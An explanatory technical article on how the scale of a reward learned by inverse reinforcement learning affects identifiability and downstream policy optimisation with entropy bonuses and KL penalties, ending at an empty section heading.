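# Choosing the reward scale in inverse reinforcement learning and its effect on policy optimisation

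## What the scale of a reward is, and why someone has to choose it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function from the behaviour of an expert, a person or system that already does a task well. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes with numbers. People use IRL when a reward is hard to write by hand. For example, a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and many other factors, and few drivers could put a number on each. An IRL algorithm searches for a reward that would explain recordings of the driving. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then usually trains a new policy to collect as much of the inferred reward as it can.

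The scale of a reward is its overall magnitude, which changes when every reward is multiplied by the same positive constant. A reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise expresses the same preferences as a reward of 100 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. Training on the two can still produce different policies, and recordings of the expert often don't show which scale to use.

### States, returns and the two stages

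The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s'). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The agent does not control how fast the room warms. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

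The return of a run through the MDP is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The value V(s) of a state s under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. J(π) is the average value of policy π over the possible starting states, and an optimal policy is one with the highest J. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines all of these for finite sets of states and actions, and allows for terminal states, which the agent never leaves and where it receives no further reward.

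IRL instead infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. It needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's reward relates to their actions. For example, the model may assume that the expert always takes the best action, or only that they take better actions more often. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that, given such a model, the algorithm looks for the reward parameters that best explain the observed behaviour, and that the recovered reward can then be used to train a policy. This second stage is called downstream policy optimisation. According to the textbook, one advantage of learning a reward instead of copying actions is that the reward may carry over to a different robot with a similar job. The textbook also warns that the problem is ill-posed, because several rewards can share an optimal policy. The simplest example is a set of rewards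 that are positive multiples of one another.

### Multiplying, adding and shaping

Multiply every reward by c and the constant comes straight out of the expectation:

E[cR₀ + γcR₁ + γ²cR₂ + …] = c · E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] = c · J(π)

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant k multiplies every policy's expected return by k. This preserves the ranking of policies but changes the differences between their returns. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that a policy whose return is ε below the optimum under the original reward is kε below it under the scaled one. A small enough k therefore puts any policy within a given tolerance of the optimum, so the tolerance is meaningless until the scale is fixed.

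A change of scale is easy to confuse with two other changes to a reward, a shift and potential shaping. A shift adds the same constant C to the reward at every step, and it can change which policies are optimal. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that potential shaping and positive scaling both preserve optimal policies.

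An MDP with three states is enough to tell them apart. The states are Start, Middle and End, where End is terminal, and γ = 0.9. From Start, the agent can go directly to End for a reward of 4, or go to Middle for a reward of 0 and then to End for a reward of 4. The direct route has a return of 4, and the detour has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

| Reward | Start to End | Start to Middle | Middle to End | Return, direct | Return, detour | Direct minus detour |
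|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Scaled, c = 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Shifted, C = 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Shaped, Φ = 2 at Start, 10 at Middle, 0 at End | 2 | 7 | −6 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Scaling widens the gap between the two returns but keeps its sign. Shaping changes the individual rewards considerably, with a large reward for entering Middle and a penalty for leaving it, but the gap stays at 0.4. Along any route the Φ terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(Start), so both returns fall by exactly 2.

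The shift reverses the ranking because the detour lasts two steps and collects the extra 1 twice, while the direct route collects it once. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked textbook answers, derives the general rule that adding C to the reward at every step of an undiscounted episode adds C times the episode's length to the return. A positive C therefore favours longer episodes, and a negative C favours shorter ones. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes a practical drawback, since a network that estimates values must now also estimate how long the episode has left to run.

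The shift changes the gap between the two routes because the episodes end. If the agent kept receiving the extra 1 at every step in End forever, both routes would gain C/(1 − γ) = 10, for returns of 14 and 13.6, and the gap would again be 0.4. In a task that never ends, a shift is potential shaping with a constant Φ. Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero at terminal states, which rules out a nonzero constant Φ when episodes end.

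Bonuses that only resemble shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) retells the example of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because its designers rewarded progress towards a goal without an equal penalty for moving away.

### Formulas in which the size of the reward counts

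The ranking argument applies to an agent that maximises only expected return. Much of IRL and modern reinforcement learning uses the reward alongside another quantity that does not scale with c.

The softmax rule is the commonest model of a noisy expert:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

The agent is more likely to choose better actions, and the temperature α sets how much more likely. With a high α it chooses almost uniformly, and with a low α it almost always takes the best action. In the three-state example with α = 1, the agent at Start takes the direct route with probability 0.60. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises this probability to 0.98. Multiplying α by 10 as well returns it to 0.60, because the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. Shaping leaves the probability at 0.60 because it doesn't change the difference in value between the actions.

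Skalse and colleagues distinguish two versions of the rule. A Boltzmann-rational agent uses the ordinary optimal Q, which is calculated as if every later choice will be optimal. A maximum causal entropy agent uses a "soft" Q that accounts for its own future randomness. The two versions coincide in the example because Middle offers no choice. Many papers write the inverse temperature, 1/α, as β, which is also the usual symbol for the KL coefficient in work on language models.

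The soft version of the rule is the exact solution of a modified training objective, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward:

maximise E[ Σ_t γᵗ (R_t + α H(π(· | s_t))) ], where H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy H measures how spread out the policy's choices are, so the bonus favours randomness by adding α to the objective for each unit of entropy. Tossing a coin at Start gives an entropy of log 2, about 0.69. With α = 1, this bonus outweighs the 0.2 loss in expected return. After the reward is scaled by 10, the loss is 2 but the bonus is still 0.69. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) builds a widely used algorithm on this objective and omits α from its equations, because dividing the reward by α has the same effect as including it.

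Language-model training more often uses a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's completion, and r is a learned reward. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this penalty is used because a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in that reward.

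Those learned rewards typically come from human comparisons of two completions, through the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The larger a completion's lead in score, the more reliably a judge prefers it. With a lead of 1, the judge prefers it 73% of the time. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the formula's predictions. Doubling every score turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 2, which raises the predicted share to 88%.

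### A harmless constant that needs a value

IRL researchers often choose the scale arbitrarily. *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data* (2020), a control engineering paper, observes that all positive multiples of a reward give the same optimal controller, so it treats one of the reward's weights as known, with no loss of generality. A softmax expert's behaviour, however, reveals the reward divided by the temperature, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, and choices alone do not reveal an unknown temperature. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026), a method for clustering unlabelled trajectories, resolves this by giving every reward unit norm and letting the temperature account for the remaining scale.

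These conventions lose nothing as descriptions of the expert. Problems arise when the reward passes to a second algorithm whose temperature, KL coefficient and learning rate were tuned for rewards of a different size. The constant is harmless in theory, but an implementation has to give it a value, and practitioners report that the choice matters. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the reward scale was the only hyperparameter of their algorithm that needed tuning, and that its best value differed between environments. *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) likewise describes the temperature as particularly sensitive to reward magnitude.

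An entropy bonus can explain those two reports, but the effect also occurs without one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) multiplied the rewards of DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, by a range of constants. The effects were large and followed no consistent pattern across environments. On a simulated running task, the agent failed to learn with factors below 0.01. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on three simulated locomotion tasks for PPO, an algorithm used in much language-model training. That scaling divides rewards by the standard deviation of cumulative returns, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of a single constant chosen in advance.

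All four reports concern rewards that people wrote by hand for standard benchmarks. Scale is arguably a bigger problem for learned rewards. Whoever writes a reward by hand at least chooses what a reward of 1 stands for, whereas the size of a fitted reward network's raw output may depend on the regulariser or on when training stopped.

The problem of choosing a scale differs between the two fields where it comes up most. In robotics-style imitation, the reward is learned from demonstrations and the new policy is often trained from scratch. Episodes run for many steps and may end early, such as when a robot falls over, so adding a constant to the reward can do harm, as can a badly chosen scale. The scale usually affects training through the temperature or the learning rate.

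In language-model training, the reward comes from preference data. Lambert calls this kind of reward modelling closely related to IRL, although the implementations differ so much that people often treat the two as separate subjects. An episode consists of one prompt and one completion, usually with γ = 1 and a single reward for the full response. Since every episode is one step long, adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount and cannot alter their ranking. The scale still matters because it determines how much weight the reward has relative to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the capable pretrained model it starts from.

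According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code for language models subtracts a mean from each learned reward and divides by a standard deviation before applying the KL penalty. That division is an implicit choice of c. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) makes the choice explicitly. To make rewards comparable across models, it ran the untrained policy over all the training prompts and normalised each reward model's scores by their mean and standard deviation. It then trained with β at 0.01 and 0.02. With this normalisation, a β of 0.02 subtracts 0.02 standard deviations of the initial model's scores for each unit of drift. Without it, the same β would have given a penalty of a different size, relative to the spread of scores, for each reward model.

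## Does the data fix the scale?

Whether behaviour reveals the scale of a reward depends on the kind of data and the behavioural model. In every case, if multiplying the expert's reward by a positive constant c would not change the data, no amount of data can identify the scale.

Skalse and colleagues carried out a general version of this test. They treat a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns data, such as a policy or a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions an agent passes through). If two rewards give the same data, no amount of data can distinguish them. The table lists the changes to a reward that leave each kind of data unchanged. One of them, S'-redistribution, moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. The table omits changes to rewards on transitions that cannot occur.

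| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Is the scale identified? | Theorem in Skalse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal expert | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal, including scaling | No | 3.2 |
| Policy of a softmax expert, α known | Shaping and S'-redistribution | Yes | 3.3 |
| Policy of a softmax expert, α unknown | Shaping, S'-redistribution and scaling | No, only R/α | Follows from 3.3 |
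| Exact numerical return of each trajectory | Shaping with Φ = 0 at starting states | Yes | 3.7 |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments, noise known | None | Yes | 3.8 |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories, noise known | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state | Yes | 3.9 |
| Noiseless comparisons | Scaling, and sometimes other changes that keep the order | No | 3.10 and 3.11 |
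| Noiseless preferences between lotteries over trajectories | Scaling, and shaping with the same Φ at every starting state | No | 3.12 |

### Optimal experts

Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B, and each choice ends the episode. An optimal expert who prefers A picks it every time, whether the reward gap between the options is 0.001 or 1,000.

The same holds in longer tasks. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a condition due to Ng and Russell for a policy π to be optimal under a reward R that depends only on the state. For every action a,

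(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The right-hand side is zero, so any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution. R = 0 is a solution too, because an agent with no preferences may do anything.

Optimal behaviour leaves open both the units of reward and how much one decision matters compared with another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if each state has a unique optimal action, an observer can give that action any positive reward and give every other action zero. The positive reward can differ from state to state.

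### Noisy experts

Now suppose the expert picks A 90% of the time. Under the softmax rule, the odds of A over B are exp(gap/α), so

gap = α ln(0.9/0.1) = α ln 9 ≈ 2.20α

The gap is 2.20 if α = 1 and 22.0 if α = 10. Both combinations predict exactly 90%, so an observer needs to know α to work out the gap.

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward scale than one who never does. Under the softmax rule, mistakes that lose more reward are less frequent, so their frequency measures how strong the expert's preference is relative to the noise. The data don't provide this measurement if the expert never picks B.

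Cao and colleagues extended the calculation to tasks with many steps. They assumed an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight α, and proved that the rewards consistent with a policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

where v is any function of the state. The terms in v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, and v is the expert's value function under the resulting reward. A count of unknowns agrees with this. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to general spaces, for tasks of fixed length.

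The temperature α multiplies the only term that comes from the data, so an observer who assumes 2α instead of α gets a reward twice as large, apart from shaping. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers rewards from the play of noisy competitors, calls this a "multiplicative scale ambiguity" and notes that a wrong temperature systematically biases the scale of the recovered reward.

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming a value for the expert's temperature. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a common convention but lists it as a limitation, because real demonstrations come from people and institutions with different levels of noise. The unit-norm convention of *TRAIL-IRL* yields a unique temperature if the rewards are also centred. For the expert who picks A 90% of the time, rewards of 0.71 and −0.71 have a mean of zero and a Euclidean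 norm of one, so the gap is 1.41 and the temperature is 0.64. That temperature depends on the choice of norm, so it doesn't measure how noisy the expert is. Separating noise from preference requires extra data, such as the expert's error rate on tasks with known stakes.

The temperature is only one part of the behavioural model, and learning the whole model is harder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) for learning a reward and a behavioural model together from a single stream of data. If the learner favours explanations that are simple overall, there are always degenerate solutions.

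### Small samples and experts who never err

Because data sets are finite, the scale is uncertain even when α is known. Suppose the observer has seen ten choices, nine of them A. The estimated log-odds are still ln 9 = 2.20, but the standard error is about 1/√(10 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.05. With α = 1, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.13 to 4.26, so the upper end is more than 30 times the lower. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,100 choices.

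If all ten choices are A, the likelihood of the data is σ(gap/α)¹⁰. This keeps rising as the gap grows, so the maximum-likelihood gap is infinite. Any finite answer comes from the fitting procedure. With α = 1, three common procedures give these gaps:

| What keeps the gap finite | Settings | Fitted gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping gradient ascent early (step size 0.1, average log-likelihood, starting from zero) | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps | 2.2, 4.6 or 6.9 |
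| Subtracting a penalty of (λ/2) × gap² from the total log-likelihood | λ = 1, 0.1 or 0.01 | 1.6, 3.4 or 5.2 |
| Setting a minimum for the estimated probability of B | 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 | 2.2, 4.6 or 6.9 |

Someone who stops after 100 steps would report the same gap as someone who had watched the expert choose B one time in ten.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests the third procedure, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is unstable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider data in which the expert never takes some action, and expect most sensible algorithms to give that action a low but positive probability. Here that is enough to rank A above B, but the scale depends on the probability assumed.

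The reward's scale becomes harder to infer from demonstrations as the expert gets better. A highly skilled driver may almost never make serious mistakes, leaving too few examples to estimate how heavily the reward should penalise them. A reward fitted to such a driver's data can rank actions correctly while its magnitude depends mostly on how long it was trained and how strongly it was regularised.

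### Comparisons and lotteries

People can also state preferences directly. A judge who always prefers the better of two trajectories reveals which is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons never identify the scale of the reward. They also show that the ambiguity is much greater in some MDPs, where any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero produces the same comparisons.

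With enough questions about lotteries, an observer can work out the ratio between any two reward gaps, but not their absolute size. If the judge is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and a third option, C, then B's reward must lie halfway between the other two. The gap from A to B therefore equals the gap from B to C, but both gaps could still be 2.20 or 22.0. This follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard result that preferences over lotteries determine a utility function up to its zero point and unit.

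A Bradley-Terry judge reveals the scale for the same reason that a softmax expert does. If the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, the reward gap between them is α ln 9. The usual formula σ(r₁ − r₂) sets α = 1, so the fitted reward is in units of log-odds, and a lead of 2.20 means a 90% preference. Fragments of trajectories are even more informative because they let the observer compare a single transition with an empty trajectory, whose return is zero. This identifies the reward of every possible transition, leaving no freedom for shaping.

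Skalse and colleagues caution that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, with the judge seeing each pair many times. Under many other kinds of noise, comparisons would not reveal the size of a gap. The unit also depends on who is judging. If a careful group of annotators prefers one completion 90% of the time and a hurried group prefers it 73% of the time, the fitted reward gap between the same two completions is 2.20 for the careful group and 1.00 for the hurried one. When the noise level is unknown, comparisons, like choices, identify only the ratio of reward to noise.

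### Assuming the wrong temperature

Assuming the wrong temperature does not change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved this for both Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy experts. For maximum causal entropy experts, it follows from the formula from Cao and colleagues. If the true temperature is α and the observer assumes α̂, the data term α log π becomes α̂ log π, so the learned reward is the true reward times α̂/α, plus shaping. Both the scaling and the shaping preserve the order of policies. An observer who assumes α = 1 for an expert with α = 10 infers a gap of 2.20 instead of 22.0, but still ranks A above B.

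The theorem holds only if the behavioural model is otherwise correct. In particular, the temperature has to be the same throughout the task. Suppose the expert makes two decisions, with a temperature of 1 for one and 10 for the other, and picks the better option 90% of the time in both. The true reward gaps between the options are 2.20 and 22.0, but an observer who assumes a single temperature infers equal gaps. If both decisions come up equally often, the observer will rate a policy that gets only the minor decision right as highly as one that gets only the major decision right.

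A wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities are more dangerous than a wrong temperature. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured errors with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when two rewards rank all policies identically. A wrong temperature gives a distance of 0. With a wrong discount, however close to the true one, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed in any environment where actions affect the next state. The same limit applies to wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal.

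Shaping is harmless only for the discount used to build it. A reward learned with an assumed discount γ̂ can contain any amount of shaping of the form γ̂Φ(s') − Φ(s). If the true discount is γ, a term (γ̂ − γ)Φ(s') is left over at every step. With γ̂ = 0.91, γ = 0.90 and Φ = 1,000 at some state, the learned reward adds a spurious 10 each time the agent enters that state. Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. Rewards of +1,000 and −1,000 for two next states cancel out if the states are equally likely, but if the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, they add 20 to the action's expected reward.

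These are worst cases, and they require large hidden terms that many fitted rewards may not contain. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards might remove some of the bad pairs. Their longer 2024 paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behavioural models sometimes caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. These results are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems but don't contradict them.

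The favourable result about temperature is limited because the distance ignores errors of scale by design. It removes shaping and divides each reward by its size before comparing them. This is the right measure if the next stage only needs to rank policies. But if the next stage adds an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, a tenfold error in the temperature becomes a tenfold error in the weight of the reward relative to that term.

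The guarantee also assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. The 2024 paper on sensitivity proves that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can produce a badly wrong ranking under any behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including the softmax models. For example, if an expert picks A 50.1% of the time, the gap is only 0.004α, and underestimating that percentage by 0.2 points from a sample reverses the gap's sign.

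### The same model in economics

Economists studied this problem for decades as dynamic discrete choice. In their model, the agent sees a private shock ε_a for each action before each decision, then picks the action with the highest total value, Q(s, a) + ε_a. The economist sees the state and the choice but not the shocks, so the agent's deterministic choices look random.

Researchers usually assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. With a scale of 1, the agent's choices follow the softmax rule with α = 1. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that discrete choice with unit-scale, mean-zero Gumbel shocks and maximum-entropy IRL with an entropy weight of 1 give the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories. No data on states and actions can therefore distinguish an agent with hidden shocks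 from one that values randomness. Changing the mean of the shocks adds a constant to Q but does not affect choices. Changing their scale has the same effect as changing α.

The convention of unit-scale shocks therefore fixes the scale of the reward. A unit-scale Gumbel shock has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a gap of 2.20 is about 1.7 standard deviations of the combined influences on the choice that the economist can't see. But the scale depends on what the data set records. If the economist starts recording something that used to be part of the shock, the remaining shocks may be smaller, in which case the same preferences will appear as larger rewards.

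A well-known application is John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. Kang uses it to illustrate the identification result of Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who showed that choice probabilities determine rewards only up to a function of the state when the transition probabilities, discount factor and shock distribution are known. Economists usually remove this freedom by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, which in the bus model is replacing the engine. If the anchor reward is set to zero, the scale still comes entirely from the assumption about the shocks, because zero stays zero when all rewards are multiplied by a constant.

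### Experts in several environments

Watching experts in more than one environment can remove most of the freedom for shaping. Suppose two experts share a reward and a temperature but differ in their discount or transition probabilities. The formula from Cao and colleagues applies to each, and subtracting one from the other eliminates the unknown reward:

α log π₁(a | s) − α log π₂(a | s) = γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] − v₁(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')] + v₂(s)

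The left side comes from the data, and the unknowns on the right are the two value functions. Each state-action pair gives one equation, so with enough actions there are more equations than unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that the equations determine the reward up to an additive constant if the environments differ enough.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for "differ enough" that a computer can check. The coefficients of v₁ and v₂ form a matrix with a row for each state and action, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The condition can fail in realistic tasks. No number of experts is enough if some part of the state evolves unaffected by the agent or the rest of the state, as the weather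 can in a farming problem or the market can in an investment problem.

None of this identifies the scale. The temperature α appears only on the data side of the equations, not in the matrix, so doubling the assumed α doubles both value functions and the reward. Observing the expert in more environments doesn't help, because a softmax expert's behaviour in every environment depends on the reward only through R/α. Even if each expert had a different unknown temperature, multiplying the reward and all the temperatures by the same constant would leave every policy unchanged. When Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues say a reward is identified "up to a constant", they mean an additive constant and assume that α is known.

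Amin and Singh studied optimal experts, which require no assumption about temperature. Their observer chooses the environments, and if it can set any transition probabilities, a few well-chosen experiments are enough to recover a state-based reward up to a shift and a positive scale. Amin and Singh call this remaining ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. To pick a single version, they shift and rescale each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

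An agent that only maximises expected return loses nothing if the reward scale is arbitrary. But a temperature or KL coefficient has the same units as the reward, so anyone who converts the reward from dollars to cents has to convert them too.

### Why "nearly optimal" needs a scale

To allow for an expert who is good but not perfect, observers often count a policy as nearly optimal if its return is within a tolerance ε of the best. This tolerance is meaningful only once the reward scale is set, because rescaling the reward also rescales the differences in return.

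The expert who picks A 90% of the time loses an average of 0.1 × gap per decision by choosing B the other 10%. That loss is 0.22 if α = 1 and 2.2 if α = 10. With ε = 0.5, the same behaviour is therefore nearly optimal if α = 1 but not if α = 10.

The same difficulty affects methods that use a tolerance to decide which rewards fit the data. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* measures how far the expert's return under a candidate reward falls short of the best possible return, and accepts the candidate if the shortfall is below a threshold. In its example, an expert always chooses a muffin over a cake or a bad vegetable soup. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1. It wrongly ranks the cake just above the muffin, for a shortfall of 0.01. Another gives the muffin and the cake −1 and the soup 1, for a shortfall of 2. A threshold of 0.05 accepts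 the first candidate, which is roughly right, and rejects the second, which ranks the soup highest.

The paper confines all rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so they cannot grow without limit, but they can still shrink. Dividing the absurd candidate by 100 gives −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01. These values are within the range and still rank the soup first, but the shortfall is now 0.02, so they pass the threshold. A reward of zero everywhere passes any threshold. Stretching every non-constant candidate to fill the whole range, as Amin and Singh do, would avoid this problem. A ratio of returns would also avoid it, since c cancels, and the paper offers a multiplicative version of its score in an appendix.

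## Where scale changes which policy is best

Multiplying a reward by c changes the best policy when the training objective contains a second term that c does not multiply. The objective then has the form

c · J(π) + K(π)

where J is the expected return under the learned reward and K is everything else, such as an entropy bonus, a KL penalty, a safety cost or another reward. An exploration bonus also counts for as long as it stays in the objective. Without K, the constant c cannot change the ranking of policies. With K, it sets how much of K the agent will give up for a unit of return.

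The direction of the change is the same for every K. Let π₁ be the best policy at scale c₁, and π₂ the best at a larger scale c₂. Since each is best at its own scale,

c₁J(π₁) + K(π₁) ≥ c₁J(π₂) + K(π₂)

c₂J(π₂) + K(π₂) ≥ c₂J(π₁) + K(π₁)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the K terms leaves (c₂ − c₁)(J(π₂) − J(π₁)) ≥ 0, so π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁. The upper line then implies that K(π₁) ≥ K(π₂). A larger scale therefore never lowers the best policy's return under the learned reward, and it never raises K, whether K measures the policy's entropy, its closeness to the reference model or its safety.

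### Reward and temperature scale together

For an agent with an entropy bonus of weight α, the best policy solves the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

V is a smoothed maximum of the Q values, and it approaches the ordinary maximum as α approaches zero.

Suppose Q and V solve these equations for a reward R and a temperature α. If we multiply R and α by the same constant c > 0, then cQ and cV solve the new equations. The right-hand side of the equation for Q becomes cR + γE[cV], which equals cQ. The right-hand side of the equation for V becomes cα log Σ exp(cQ/(cα)), which equals cV because the constants inside the exponential cancel. This solution is unique when γ < 1 and rewards are bounded. The new policy, exp((cQ − cV)/(cα)), equals the original one, so the policy depends only on the ratio of reward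 to temperature. For example, 10R trained at α = 10 gives the same policy in every state as R trained at α = 1.

Scaling the reward alone does change the policy. The expert from the previous section picks A over B 90% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 2.20 if α = 1. Training on that gap at α = 1 gives:

| Scale c | Reward gap | Odds of A over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.25 to 1 | 55% |
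| 1 | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 22.0 | 3.5 billion to 1 | Nearly 100% |

Multiplying the reward by c raises the odds to the power c, so the last row is 9¹⁰.

A is the likelier choice in all three rows, so an agent that always took its most likely action would behave the same in each. In longer tasks, scale can change the most likely action, because V includes a bonus for future randomness. Suppose going left leads to a state with a single action worth 1, and going right leads to a state with ten actions worth 0 each. With α = 1 and γ = 1, the soft value is 1 on the left and log 10 ≈ 2.30 on the right, so the agent goes right 79% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the left side to 10 and leaves the right side at 2.30, so the agent almost always goes left. The most likely action changes from right to left when the rewards are multiplied by c = 2.30.

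Haarnoja and colleagues' soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm can go wrong in a similar way. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) studied simulated vehicle and quadrotor tasks in which the entropy term made SAC behave badly. Its remedy was to train another Q network without the entropy bonus and use its values wherever the two networks disagreed strongly. This mostly corrected the behaviour in both tasks. The remedy acts only in states where the entropy term misleads SAC, whereas a larger reward scale would reduce randomness everywhere, including where it helps exploration.

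*Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (Liu, Gu and Liu, 2020) points out that many policy-gradient algorithms, including common versions of PPO, add the entropy bonus to the policy's loss but leave it out of the value estimates. An agent trained this way gets no bonus for reaching a state with many options, but the reward scale still affects how random its choices are in each state.

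### Passing on the temperature with the reward

Because reward and temperature scale together, an error in the temperature assumed during IRL cancels if the same temperature is used for training.

Let g be the expert's true reward gap between A and B, and α the expert's true temperature. The expert's log-odds are g/α. An observer who assumes a temperature of α̂ infers a gap of α̂g/α. Training on that gap at a temperature of α_train produces log-odds of

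(α̂/α_train) × (g/α)

When α_train = α̂, the agent's log-odds exactly match the expert's, even if α̂ was wrong. For example, an observer who assumes α̂ = 10 for the 90% expert infers a gap of 22.0. An agent trained on that reward at α = 10 picks A 90% of the time. If someone else trains an agent on the same reward at their software's default of α = 1, it almost always picks A.

In tasks with many steps, assuming a temperature of α̂ when a maximum causal entropy expert's is α likewise multiplies the learned reward by α̂/α, apart from shaping. Training at α̂ restores the expert's reward-to-temperature ratio, and shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged as long as the discount and transition probabilities are the ones used for inference. A learned reward should therefore be reported with its temperature, and anyone who rescales the reward should rescale the temperature by the same factor.

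This procedure also reproduces the expert's mistakes. An engineer who wants to outperform the expert can train at a lower temperature. At a third of α̂, the odds of choosing A rise from 9:1 to 729:1 (9³:1). That is an improvement if the expert chose B by mistake. But if the expert sometimes had a good reason for choosing B that the data set doesn't record, like the private shocks in economic models, the agent will almost never choose B even when that reason applies.

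The scale error cancels only when the reward is traded off against an entropy bonus with weight α̂. It still distorts the trade-off with a KL penalty whose coefficient was tuned on another reward, or with a safety cost measured in its own units.

### Experiments with soft actor-critic

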